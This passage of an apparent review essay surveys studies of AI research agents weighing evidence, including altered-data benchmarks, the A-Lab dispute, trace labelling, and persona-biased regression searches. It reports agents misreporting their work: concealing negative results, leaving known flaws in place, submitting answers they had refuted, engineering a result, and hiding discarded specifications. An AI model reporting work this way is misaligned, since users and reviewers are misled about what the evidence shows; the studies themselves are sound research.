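The withdrawn files probably make the agents look worse than they are. With PECAM1 gone, an agent can look up the other three genes, see that none of them marks endothelial cells, and infer PECAM1 by elimination. This inference uses the data, but it lowers EGA unless the agent also flags the gap. The agent could also skip the file and eliminate the other three from memory, because they are well-known markers of other cells, and EGA doesn't distinguish the two cases. In about one in five correct runs, the agent ignores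 the withdrawal but follows the reversal, which fits elimination. In a similar share, it ignores both edits, as it would if it were recalling the answer. The reversed files are the cleaner test because their data support a definite answer.

Haiku 4.5, the least accurate agent, has the highest EGA. It also answered the fewest questions without data, so it may have had fewer remembered answers to draw on. Part of its lead comes from changing its answer when files were withdrawn, without mentioning that they were missing. Under the strict variant, all six agents fall to between 17 and 28 per cent. With only six agents, the inverse relation between accuracy and EGA isn't statistically significant.

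### Hiding the gene names

An agent might stick to its answer on a reversed file because it already knows an answer or because it analyses the data badly. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions with a meaningless code, such as G21386, in the data, the question, the options and the background. The evidence stayed the same, but the agent could no longer use what it had learned about the genes.

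When the names were removed, the Claude agents' accuracy on these questions without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give. Their accuracy with data hardly changed (94 per cent with names, 91 per cent without). The share of their runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent, and EGA rose from 39 to 69 per cent. The share of reversals followed also rose from 53 to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 53 to 87 per cent for GPT-5.6-Terra. So the agents were already able to analyse the reversed data when the names were present.

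This is the study's best evidence that familiar answers compete with the data, because it varies familiarity and holds the evidence fixed. The manipulation isn't quite clean, since an agent can also use a gene's name to interpret a measurement, and Zhang and Li accept that prior knowledge may not be the only explanation. The models also still recognised one study from its background text, but this doesn't account for the result, because the Claude agents still rise from 54 to 93 per cent when that study's question is excluded.

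A comparison within the main experiment fits this explanation less well. If knowing the answer makes agents ignore the data, they should follow fewer reversals on questions they can answer correctly without data. They followed slightly more, 62 per cent compared with 57 per cent on questions they had answered wrongly without data. Zhang and Li reasonably regard the experiment with hidden names as the more direct test, because the questions differ in many ways besides familiarity, but a correct answer without data evidently doesn't predict which reversals an agent will ignore.

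They also tried four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a set of statistical-genetics problems whose synthetic data leaves little to remember. The Claude agents' answers changed to match the edited data 53 per cent of the time, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47 per cent). But Opus 5.5 got only 42 per cent of the original problems right, Sonnet 5 got 17 per cent, and Haiku 4.5 got none. Without familiar answers to interfere, the agents were limited mainly by the quality of their analysis.

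### When distrusting the data is reasonable

A biologist might side with the agents that kept PECAM1. If a file shows PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, with exactly the profile expected of PECAM1, somebody has probably mixed up two columns. Zhang and Li had in fact swapped them. In another question, they moved the activity of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, from rods to cones. Sonnet 5 found it highest in cones, concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered rods. This inference about the file was correct, and Bayes' rule supports it, because such a retina is extremely unlikely and labelling errors are common.

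Zhang and Li reply that in most runs that kept the original answer, the agents never mentioned a conflict, whereas a scientist who overrules a measurement would be expected to explain why. They add that agents followed reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than reversals overall (67 per cent against 61 per cent). They also object that the agents were suspicious only of evidence that contradicted the expected answer.

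The point about silence is the most persuasive, because a reader of the silent runs would assume that the data supported the answer, whereas Sonnet's reader can see that it overruled the data and can check the labels. The silent agents may still have detected a problem. Each agent also had to rate how well the data supported its answer, and agents claimed full support in only 13 per cent of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal, compared with 84 per cent of the runs that followed the reversal.

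The evidence on ordinary-looking reversals is mixed. Agents followed 81 per cent of reversals in which a gene's activity moved from one cell type to another, although this group includes the implausible retina reversal. They followed only 17 per cent in questions that compare a gene's activity between conditions, such as healthy and diseased tissue. If reasonable distrust explained the failures, the results should be closer to the opposite. But the first group contains only three questions and the second only two, so a single odd question could produce the pattern.

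The study is small because Zhang and Li had to build and check every edit by hand. For Sonnet 5, the 95 per cent interval for the share of reversals it followed runs from 30 to 74 per cent. The 18 questions are also unusual because a single statistic decides each one and the answer is already published. A system working on an open question has no published answer to recall, though it may recall the answer to a similar question, as the agent in the tank does.

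### A wrong law that predicts well

Checking a law against new data can also fail as a safeguard. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, built pairs of simulated worlds called Synthetic Universes, in which one world follows a textbook law and the other follows a slightly altered version. In the altered worlds, gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2, spring force grows with displacement to the power 1.3 instead of 1, and drag grows with speed to the power 1.6 instead of 1. An agent running in Claude Code receives a table of observations with neutral variable names, analyses it with Python, and reports a law.

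Chauhan grades each law in two ways. The predictive test runs the law forward to predict an unseen continuation of the data and a new trajectory with different starting conditions. The law passes if its error, as a fraction of a fixed scale, is at most 0.10 on both. The other test checks whether the law has the same form as the one that generated the data.

On altered drag, all five runs passed the predictive test, but only one recovered the law. In one of the other four, the agent fitted the exponent freely and got about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. It then reported ordinary linear drag because that was simpler. The linear law passed the test with errors of 0.023 on the continuation and 0.084 on the new trajectory.

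Doubling the speed doubles the drag under the linear law and roughly triples it under the altered one (2^1.6 ≈ 3.0), so the two laws are easy to tell apart over a wide range of speeds. But drag removes energy, and Chauhan notes that different laws can produce similar trajectories in systems that lose energy. Similarly, in a pendulum run, the agent reported a linear law that is accurate only for small swings, and the test data did not expose the error.

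Altered gravity produced the opposite result. Four of five runs recovered an exponent near 2.3, but only one passed the predictive test. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the constants accumulated over several orbits and spoiled the predictions. Under an exact inverse-square law, an orbit retraces the same ellipse, but under the altered law its closest point shifts on every lap. One agent used this shift to reject the exponent 2 and arrive at about 2.30. Newton's law is at least as famous as linear drag, so fame alone doesn't decide whether an agent will abandon a law. How visible the discrepancy is in the data probably matters more.

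Chauhan planned 60 trials but had graded only 22 when the paper appeared. Twenty were on altered worlds, where 8 passed the predictive test and 5 recovered the law. The other two were matched controls on textbook worlds, one for the spring and one for gravity, with none for drag. Chauhan had also not finished checking whether the observations were good enough to tell the laws apart. Chauhan therefore makes no claim about how much familiarity hurts, only that predicting well and finding the mechanism are separate achievements.

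The drag run is still troubling because the agent reported "linear drag" when its own fit gave an exponent of 1.54. A preference for simple laws is often sound, and the 1.54 may have had a wide margin of error. But a reader who sees only "linear drag" and a successful prediction cannot judge whether simplicity was a good enough reason to override the fit.

### Altered physics on a larger scale

Larger benchmarks use the same idea of changing a known law so that recall gives the wrong answer. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) took 12 textbook laws and made 108 altered versions by changing operators or exponents, for example turning a square into a cube, and adjusting the units of a constant so that the equation still made physical sense. Easy versions are one or two changes from the original, medium ones are one or two changes further, and hard ones are further still. Each version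 appears alone, in a simple system and in a complex system, for a total of 324 tasks. In the systems, the outputs the agent measures also depend on other equations, which it is given. The agent chooses its own experiments and succeeds if its final equation has the right form, even if the constants are wrong.

GPT-5 recovered 76 per cent of the laws overall. When the law stood alone, it found 90 per cent of the easy laws and 88 per cent of the hard ones, so moving further from the textbook made little difference. When the same hard laws were inside complex systems, it found only 40 per cent of them, so the extra failures must come mostly from the difficulty of untangling the system. Weaker models had trouble with the hard laws even when the law stood alone. OpenAI's o4-mini dropped from 89 per cent on easy laws to 53 per cent on hard ones. The drop could be due to recall, but the hard laws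 are also more complicated, and a success rate doesn't show whether the wrong answers were textbook laws or something else.

Newer models don't necessarily do better. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three newer models on NewtonBench in a simple loop of reasoning and experiment. Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered 67 per cent of the laws, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 47 per cent and Gemini-3.7-Flash 38 per cent. None of them found more than 13 per cent of the hard laws in complex systems. But these are relatively small or fast models, and the largest current ones may well do better.

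*PhysGym* (2025) keeps the physics of its 97 problems unchanged and varies how much information the task description provides. If an agent succeeds only when the description contains familiar terms, it is probably relying on recall.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in 22 simulated worlds that depart from textbook physics, with features such as invisible particles, extra dimensions, forces that reverse direction over time, and forces that fade exponentially with distance. The agent releases test particles, watches how they move, and submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, marks the explanation against criteria written by people. To pass a world, the agent needs a prediction error below 10 per cent, measured against the natural spread of the trajectories, and an explanation score of at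 least 0.9 out of 1.

GPT-5.5 had the lowest typical prediction error, 0.002 compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7 passed half of the worlds at least once in five attempts, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.5. Both errors are far below the threshold, so most failures were probably due to the explanation. The two models had nearly equal average explanation scores (0.61 for Opus 4.7 and 0.59 for GPT-5.5, both ± 0.03), so the gap in pass rates comes from how often an explanation was almost completely right.

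The models also used additional experiments differently. After four rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving significantly, but its predictions kept getting better. Opus 4.7 improved at both with more rounds. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as GPT-5.5 settling on a law early and then tuning its parameters. They also found that GPT-5.5's failures were mostly failures to consider the right kind of law. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar in NewtonBench, where a code-running tool hurt the stronger models because they began refining a formula before exploring enough.

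The marker may favour Opus 4.7's explanations because it belongs to the same model family. Wiemann and colleagues note that it preferred GPT-5.5's explanations when the agents had only two, four or eight rounds, which a simple bias towards Claude would not produce, but they don't rule out bias. Results from Yu and colleagues also support the distinction between prediction and explanation. When they gave Gemini-3.7-Flash a scaffold that records hypotheses and evidence, its prediction error in DiscoverPhysics fell from 0.121 to 0.012, while its explanation score went from 0.54 to 0.51.

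Agents in DiscoverPhysics have an advantage over those in Zhang and Li's study because their opening prompt includes a warning that the laws of physics may differ from our own. A system that analyses real data gets no such warning when the textbook answer is wrong.

### The A-Lab's new materials

In a physical laboratory, the expected answer may come from the design of the experiment instead of a model's memory. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic compounds that computer calculations predict to be stable. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

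Robots mixed and heated powders, then recorded how each product scattered X-rays. The resulting pattern of peaks depends on how the atoms are arranged. Because nobody had made the target compounds before, the team calculated their expected patterns from predicted structures. Machine-learning software proposed which compounds were present in a product, and an automated fit, Rietveld refinement, adjusted the proposed structures to match the measured pattern. A run counted as a success if the target made up most of the product.

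In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. They judged the automated fits unreliable and thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered structures. The predictions put each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal, but two similar metals often share positions at random, and the disordered version may have been known for years.

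The software could have recognised a disordered product only if its candidates included a disordered structure. Ordered and disordered versions of a compound can share their strong peaks and differ mainly in a few weak ones, which only the ordered version has. If the software considers only the ordered target, it may find a tolerable match and report success. According to Leeman and colleagues, the right answer was the familiar compound, but the software reported the new one because the laboratory had set out to make it.

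Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, responded publicly that a human could produce better fits than the software and that the paper aimed to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the robotics, but the claim of novelty depends on identifying the materials correctly. That requires fitting both the ordered and disordered structures and comparing the results, so a better fit to the ordered structure alone would not be enough. Zhang and Li's method could be adapted to test the software directly, by giving it simulated patterns from disordered compounds and counting how often it still reports the ordered target.

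## Failing to revise a belief after contrary evidence

An agent can choose the right test, get a result that contradicts its hypothesis, and report the hypothesis anyway. In the tank, it might omit the 5-metre reading from its fit. It might note that the reading is too low for the inverse-square law and still report that law. Or it might attribute the low reading to a detector fault without checking the detector.

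### Three traces

Ríos-García and colleagues describe a case in which they think an agent ignored a useful result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It asked a tool for molecules with a particular chemical formula and received 20 candidates, including the correct one. It then made an unrelated calculation and began simulating the spectra of one structure after another. According to the researchers, it was guessing and never used the list to narrow the choice. However, the agent wrote that it was looking back at the list for methyl esters, and the next structure it tried was a methyl ester, so it may have used the list badly rather than not at all.

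*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that recognised a conflict between its claim and its evidence but left the claim unchanged. The agent compared a simple statistical model with a neural network at forecasting the heating and cooling demand of buildings, and the simple model won by 22.4 per cent. But the neural network had barely learned anything, explaining less than 8 per cent of the variance when the agent expected more than 60. When it reviewed its own work, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable". It neither retrained the network nor withdrew the claim, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4 per cent figure.

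In another of Ríos-García and colleagues' traces, Sonnet 4.5 dismissed evidence that it had recognized as contradicting its hypothesis. It suspected that a molecule was an isopropyl ester, which has two identical methyl groups containing six hydrogen atoms in total. The simulated spectrum showed those six hydrogens, but the measured spectrum showed only three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer anyway, reasoning that simulations are approximate. A simulation can put a peak in slightly the wrong place, but the six hydrogens follow from the structure, so approximation cannot account for the difference. Reminding the agent of the result would not have helped, because it had already read the result correctly.

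### Labelling the steps of a trace

Ríos-García and colleagues measured how common such failures are by running agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Four domains mainly require the agent to carry out a procedure: molecular simulation, building models of catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict material properties, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three require it to find something hidden: the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution, or the layout of a resistor network. Planning a chemical synthesis falls in between. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all released in 2024 or 2025.

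The analysis of reasoning uses a much smaller sample of 626 traces, all from ReAct, a scaffold in which the model writes out its reasoning along with each action. Sonnet 4.5, itself one of the models under test, labelled the traces in two passes. In the first, it marked hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, commitments and final answers. In the second, it linked them with arrows, for example from a test to the evidence it produced, from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicts, or from a hypothesis to its revised version. A program then searched each resulting graph for predefined patterns. Evidence with no outgoing arrow counts as ignored, and a trace with no arrow from a hypothesis to a revised one counts as a trace in which beliefs never changed.

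| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Beliefs never updated | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |
| A hypothesis left untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |

Each model's figures are averages across the task environments. A passage in the paper's appendix gives much lower rates of revision after refutation, 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 1 per cent for GPT-4o, without explaining the discrepancy. Only the rates in the table are consistent with the paper's main results.

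### What the rates measure

The 68 per cent is the share of traces in which the agent left at least one result unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that gathers more results therefore has more chances to be counted. This may be why Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and made the most tool calls, has the highest rate of ignored evidence as well as the highest rate of revision. The labelling rules also treat every reply from a tool as evidence, even a message confirming that a file has been saved. Agents rarely need to draw a conclusion from such messages, which may help explain why they ignored evidence in 82 per cent of traces on procedural tasks but in 60 per cent on tasks with a hidden answer.

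Not every task required a revision, since an agent has nothing to revise if a simulation runs as planned or its first guess about a molecule is right. Yet the 71 and 26 per cent are shares of all traces, including those without contrary evidence. The paper doesn't report the share of contradicted hypotheses that agents went on to revise, which would be more useful. The closest figure it gives is the share of traces with a contradiction that no revision or alternative hypothesis resolved, which was 23 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, 24 per cent for GPT-4o and 8 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. These shares are much lower than the headline rates, but they measure actual failures to respond to a conflict.

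The low rate of independent tests is harder to excuse. An agent that identifies ions in a solution should confirm each one with more than one kind of test, because different ions can react similarly. But agents ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in at most 10 per cent of traces in every group of tasks, including tasks with a hidden answer.

The labelling probably makes agents look worse than they are. Ríos-García and colleagues told the labelling model to leave out an arrow whenever it was unsure, and they define both ignored evidence and unchanged beliefs by missing arrows. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with the model on 95.7 per cent of items, slightly more than they agreed with each other. But the experts seem to have judged only the labels the model made, so their check would not reveal the ones it missed.

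In one of the paper's own examples, GPT-4o was setting up a simulation of silicon and got a series of errors because it mistook a directory for a file. By the last error quoted, its script pointed to a file inside that directory, so the agent had apparently corrected the mistake without saying so, although the researchers present it as a belief the agent never revised. The agent next hypothesized that it had heated the material too fast, which may have been wrong but was a different mistake.

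A separate experiment avoids the labelling problem. Ríos-García and colleagues took tasks that agents solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, and started new runs with most of an earlier failed run already in the conversation, as if the agent had produced it. When only the last step or two were missing, success fell to 12 per cent or less in identifying molecules and ions, but stayed at 40 per cent or more in predicting material properties. Agents therefore rarely recovered from a mistaken line of reasoning when they had to identify an unknown molecule or ion. Some of the drop in the ion task may have occurred because the scaffold repeated the earlier run's actions on a limited sample, so an agent that noticed the mistake may have had too little left for new tests.

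### A quarter of categorised failures

Yu and colleagues looked only at runs that had failed, which removes the problem of runs that needed no revision because the first answer was right. They used a ReAct agent with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on NewtonBench's altered physical laws and on ActiveSciBench-Chem, where the agent must find how the speed of an enzyme reaction depends on concentrations, temperature and acidity. They sorted the failures into four categories:

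- Grounding errors are claims that the agent's own data do not support, such as misread or invented results.
- Exploration errors occur when the agent considers too narrow a range of hypotheses or doesn't follow up a relevant lead.
- Cognitive errors occur when the agent recognises that evidence conflicts with a hypothesis but does not revise its belief.
- Implementation errors are faulty executions of a sound idea, for example a miscopied formula or a submission in the wrong format.

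Cognitive errors made up roughly a quarter of the categorised failures on both benchmarks. Grounding errors were the most common on NewtonBench, and exploration errors were the most common on ActiveSciBench-Chem. The cognitive category covers conflicts that the agent explained away or merely noted, but not results it never used.

The figure of a quarter is a share of failures, not of all runs, and it comes from one small, fast model. Most failures had a different main cause. An agent that never thinks of the right law, or misreads its measurements, will not reach the right answer just by being more willing to change its mind. Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that a better scaffold can repair such failures, as do Bisht and colleagues, but Yu and colleagues report that their scaffold reduces them.

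### Dismissing the correct explanation

Fei and colleagues tested agents on complete research projects. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven fields. For each task, they gave the agent the state of knowledge and an unresolved question but withheld the paper's conclusion. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task once, making 800 runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent had to plan the study, search the literature, run the analysis, write a report and review its own work.

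In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tested how accurately models could detect slip in sensor signals that it had simulated itself. No model exceeded 85 per cent, and the agent declared its hypothesis refuted. In its discussion, it asked whether the simulated data might be harder to classify than real data, so that the test underestimated the achievable accuracy. It answered, "This is plausible." This was the right alternative explanation, but the agent then dismissed it with three arguments:

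- Analysing the signals by frequency had improved accuracy in a certain pattern. But the agent had built that pattern into the data.
- The models had scored 100 per cent in a condition without any touch. But this gave no indication of how hard it was to detect slip.
- Two different types of model had performed differently. But the comparison was not like for like, and it didn't address whether the data were too hard for both.

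The agent also had direct evidence for the alternative. In an earlier version of its simulation, slip signals had amplitudes of 0.4 to 1.2 and accuracy reached 100 per cent. In the final version, the amplitude was only about 0.15 and there was a lot of noise. Fei and colleagues conclude that the agent engineered the negative result. The agent's motive is less certain, since a score of 100 per cent can be a good reason to make a test harder. But accuracy evidently depended on how strong the agent made the signal, so the simulation could not show what accuracy is achievable on real data. The agent favoured a negative conclusion, so a preference for positive findings can't explain the error.

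An agent can also keep the general idea behind a hypothesis after the hypothesis has been refuted. In a study of battery ageing, Qwen3.7-Max predicted that different ageing processes would dominate under different conditions, but its own battery model showed that the loss of usable lithium dominated throughout. The agent then looked for transitions between the mechanisms that cause this loss. That could be a reasonable new hypothesis, but it kept the agent within the same framework. Fei and colleagues note that the agent had found a paper with a method better suited to the original question, fitting measured voltage curves, but never returned to it.

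### How often agents left known flaws in place

Fei and colleagues sorted the failures in all 800 runs into 45 patterns. In the most common, which occurred in 82.5 per cent of runs, agents found a severe flaw during self-review but delivered the work without fixing it. In 78.1 per cent, they overstated their findings while concealing negative results or failed attempts. In 60.8 per cent, they acknowledged counterevidence during the analysis but ignored it in their conclusions. A single run can show all three patterns.

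An AI agent assigned these labels after reading each run's code, data, logs and report. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, about 85 per cent of the patterns the agent reported matched the experts' labels, and it found about 81 per cent of the patterns the experts had identified. But Fei and colleagues do not give the agreement for each pattern, and they have less confidence in the group that includes unfixed flaws, because those labels require more judgment. The agent found about 16 of the 45 patterns in the average run, so a label doesn't necessarily mean the run was unusually bad.

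The set-up also contributes to the 82.5 per cent. Every agent had to look for flaws in its own report, but the system didn't require it to change the report afterwards. Limits on time and tokens may have prevented agents from fixing some flaws in their experiments, but they could still have revised their claims, since rewording an abstract takes almost no time or tokens.

Fei and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a "metacognitive loop", meaning the ability to check and revise one's results and question one's approach. This describes the failures more than it explains them. Bisht and colleagues suggest that the training data may be a cause. Published papers report final conclusions but seldom the hypotheses researchers abandoned, so a model trained on them sees few examples of when to give up a hypothesis. This is plausible, but neither group tested it by changing what a model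 was trained on.

### Dropping hypotheses too soon

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed agents working on two questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The second was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike those it is suited to. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

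Both agents committed to an approach early. The agent working on the persona question planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. After a quick test of the first gave some positive results, it dropped the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. They both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach later.

The agents usually started with their boldest hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and abandoned it when the test failed. The agent working on tabular data rejected each of its initial hypotheses this way, then settled on writing a paper about a negative result. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, objected that a few failed signals do not rule out a useful one.

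Bayes' rule shows why this is also a failure to weigh evidence. Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent and runs a small experiment that would detect a real effect 30 per cent of the time and report a nonexistent one 5 per cent of the time. A negative result would then occur 70 per cent of the time if the effect is real and 95 per cent of the time if it isn't, so it should lower the probability of the hypothesis only to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.95), or 42 per cent. An agent that drops the hypothesis at this point has overreacted to weak evidence. The agent that kept its isopropyl ester made the opposite error, because the evidence against it was strong. Telling agents to revise more readily would make overreaction to weak evidence worse.

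After the agents committed to an approach, criticism changed their wording more than their research. They could submit drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, such as that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which is more honest than the abstract about heating and cooling demand but left the weak experiments unchanged.

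Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents changed their conclusions in response to some contrary results. Late in the persona project, the agent compared its method with a rival method given the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The evidence comes from very few runs, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, had nearly all the same problems.

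In the project on tabular data, a replication on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, so the agent examined the statistics and found an error. This check was good practice, as long as the agent examined welcome results just as carefully.

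## How a stated belief changes the analysis

Researchers can test whether an agent treats welcome and unwelcome results alike by giving several agents the same data but different opinions. If the agents' conclusions differ in line with their opinions, the opinions must have caused the difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 160 agents.

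### Four questions and eight personas

The researchers chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects adolescents' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. Each question came with a large dataset about real people. For each question, they wrote two opposing personas, which were short descriptions of a scientist for the agent to play. For immigration and coffee, the personas disagreed about whether the effect was good or bad. For social media and gut bacteria, one persona believed the effect existed and the other doubted it.

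The anti-immigration persona wants much tougher immigration laws and thinks the evidence generally shows that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The pro-immigration persona wants the laws relaxed and thinks immigration may even increase support for social programmes. Both received the same instruction to analyse the data "rigorously using your best statistical judgment", and neither was told to reach a particular result.

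Twenty agents played each persona, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds. A specification is one combination of outcome, sample, control variables, model and method of inference. The agent could see all its earlier results when it designed the next round. At the end, it picked one of its 100 specifications as its main finding.

Miao and colleagues call this "belief-only priming", but their prompts go a little further than stating a belief. The pro-immigration persona also "approach[es] empirical analysis from this perspective" and trusts its own judgment about which findings are most credible. Every round opens with a reminder of that perspective. This comes close to asking the agent to analyse the data in character, although it doesn't ask for any particular answer. The belief belongs to the role the agent plays, whereas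 in ordinary use it would belong to the user. A model may well react differently to "you believe" and "I believe", and this experiment tested only the first.

### The gap on immigration and welfare

The immigration question has a human benchmark because 73 research teams had already analysed the same international survey data. In *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), Borjas and Breznau showed that the teams' results tended to match their prior views. Miao and colleagues labelled 42 of these teams pro- or anti-immigration based on how strongly each had believed beforehand that immigration reduces support for welfare. The human gap therefore reflects the teams' expectations and not necessarily their politics.

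The estimates give the change in the probability that a person supports government welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the two groups of human teams differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. Those of the two groups of agents differed by 0.020, which is 72 per cent of the human gap before rounding. This difference is large compared with the median estimate of −0.0017 that Miao and colleagues later found when they pooled 4,392 specifications from these agents and from 20 with no stated belief.

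Nobody assigned beliefs to the human teams at random, so some of the gap between them may come from differences in training or discipline that go along with the beliefs. The agents differed only in their personas, so the cause of their gap is much clearer.

Miao and colleagues then repeated the experiment after shuffling the immigration figures at random among the 107 or so combinations of country and survey year, so that there was no real relation to find. They left everything else unchanged. The personas still ended up 0.008 apart. In shuffled data, some specifications give positive estimates by chance and others negative ones, so an agent that favours one sign can find it. If an agent had 100 independent estimates scattered normally around zero, the largest would on average lie about 2.5 standard deviations above zero and the smallest as far below. An agent's specifications overlap heavily,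 so it has less room than this to choose a result, but evidently enough to produce the gap between the personas.

The gap was two and a half times as large on the real data. This may be partly because the real measures of immigration consistently point in different directions, as the next experiment-by-experiment comparison of choices shows.

The agents' opposing results looked more certain than the human teams' did. The Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 count as statistically significant. The gap in Z was 5.7 between the two groups of agents and 0.6 between the two groups of human teams. An agent ran its 100 specifications in 15 minutes for $1.68.

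Agents with opposing personas also reached different conclusions on the other three questions. The gap on immigration persisted when Miao and colleagues replaced Claude Code with Codex running GPT-5.4. It also persisted when every agent had to estimate the effect of the immigrant share on a combined score for welfare support, so the freedom to choose an outcome and a measure of immigration can't fully explain the gap.

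### From the first round to the final choice

In the first round, opposing personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then grew from round to round, and grew again when the agents chose their main finding. Write G₁ and G₁₀ for the gap between the personas' average estimates in the first and tenth rounds, and G for the gap between their final choices. Then

G = G₁ + (G₁₀ − G₁) + (G − G₁₀)

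Miao and colleagues call the first bracket exploration and the second selection. Both contributed substantially on every question.

Exploration is easiest to see in how the agents measured immigration. They could use the stock (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (net migration over a period). With other choices held equal, using a flow measure multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 5.3, while using a stock measure multiplied them by 0.11. The pro-immigration agents' odds of using flows were 2.2 times those of the anti-immigration agents, and their odds of using stocks were 0.62 times as high. Across all the choices that Miao and colleagues catalogued, the pro-immigration agents tended to favour those that gave more positive results (a rank correlation of 0.72).

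A researcher can defend either measure. But an agent that tries both, and then runs more variations on the one whose results fit its belief, will drift towards that belief even if it can justify each step. The agents seem to have learned from their results which choices led to the answer they preferred. They probably didn't start with a plan for reaching it, because the gap was close to zero in the first round.

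In one example from the logs, two agents ran almost the same simple regression and got almost the same small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as consistently negative and took them to mean that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent described them as small, mostly negative and not significant. It wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to add country fixed effects, which absorb stable differences between countries so that the model compares each country with itself over time.

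The pro-immigration agent's criticism is sound, and many statisticians would have made it. The correction doesn't favour its side, because across all the specifications country fixed effects made a positive estimate somewhat less likely (an odds ratio of 0.75). The bias lies in when the agents looked for problems. Only the agent with the unwelcome result looked for a confound, although the same confound threatened both results. The agent in the tank made the same mistake when it checked for faults only if its exponent differed from 2. We can't tell from two quotations how often the agents did this, but one-sided checking would produce the kind of widening gap that Miao and colleagues observed.

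In the selection step, each agent had to shortlist ten specifications and then choose one. On every question, the final choices were closer to the personas' beliefs than the average specification from the tenth round. The agent also had to write a clean script, without comments, that reproduced only the chosen result, so anyone who received just that script would not know that the other 99 specifications existed.

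### Why reviewers passed the reports

An AI agent checked each final script and repaired any faulty statistical inference. A second agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, then judged whether the analysis had an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86 per cent), and the gaps between personas are calculated only from these. Opposing personas had similar pass rates. Without the repairs, fewer analyses would probably have passed.

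Miao and colleagues also recruited reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field. Three of them rated each of 40 analyses without knowing about the persona or that an AI agent had done the work. A majority passed 31 of the 40. But the reviewers often disagreed, and the average reviewer passed only 69 per cent.

The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70 per cent. Two reviewers who passed 86 and 78 per cent of analyses at random would agree about as often. So if the AI reviewer passed its usual share of these 40, its agreement with the experts was no better than chance. The human ratings still support the main point without the AI reviewer, because the experts accepted analyses from both sides of each question.

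The reviewers had little chance of noticing the selection. They received the research question, a description of the data, and a summary of the chosen specification. The example summaries in the paper list the outcome, sample, controls and model, but not the estimate. Reviewers were also instructed, reasonably, not to treat a choice as a mistake just because it differed from their own. So they judged whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis, and usually decided that one could. They could not tell from the summary whether the agent had picked that analysis from 100 candidates because of its result.

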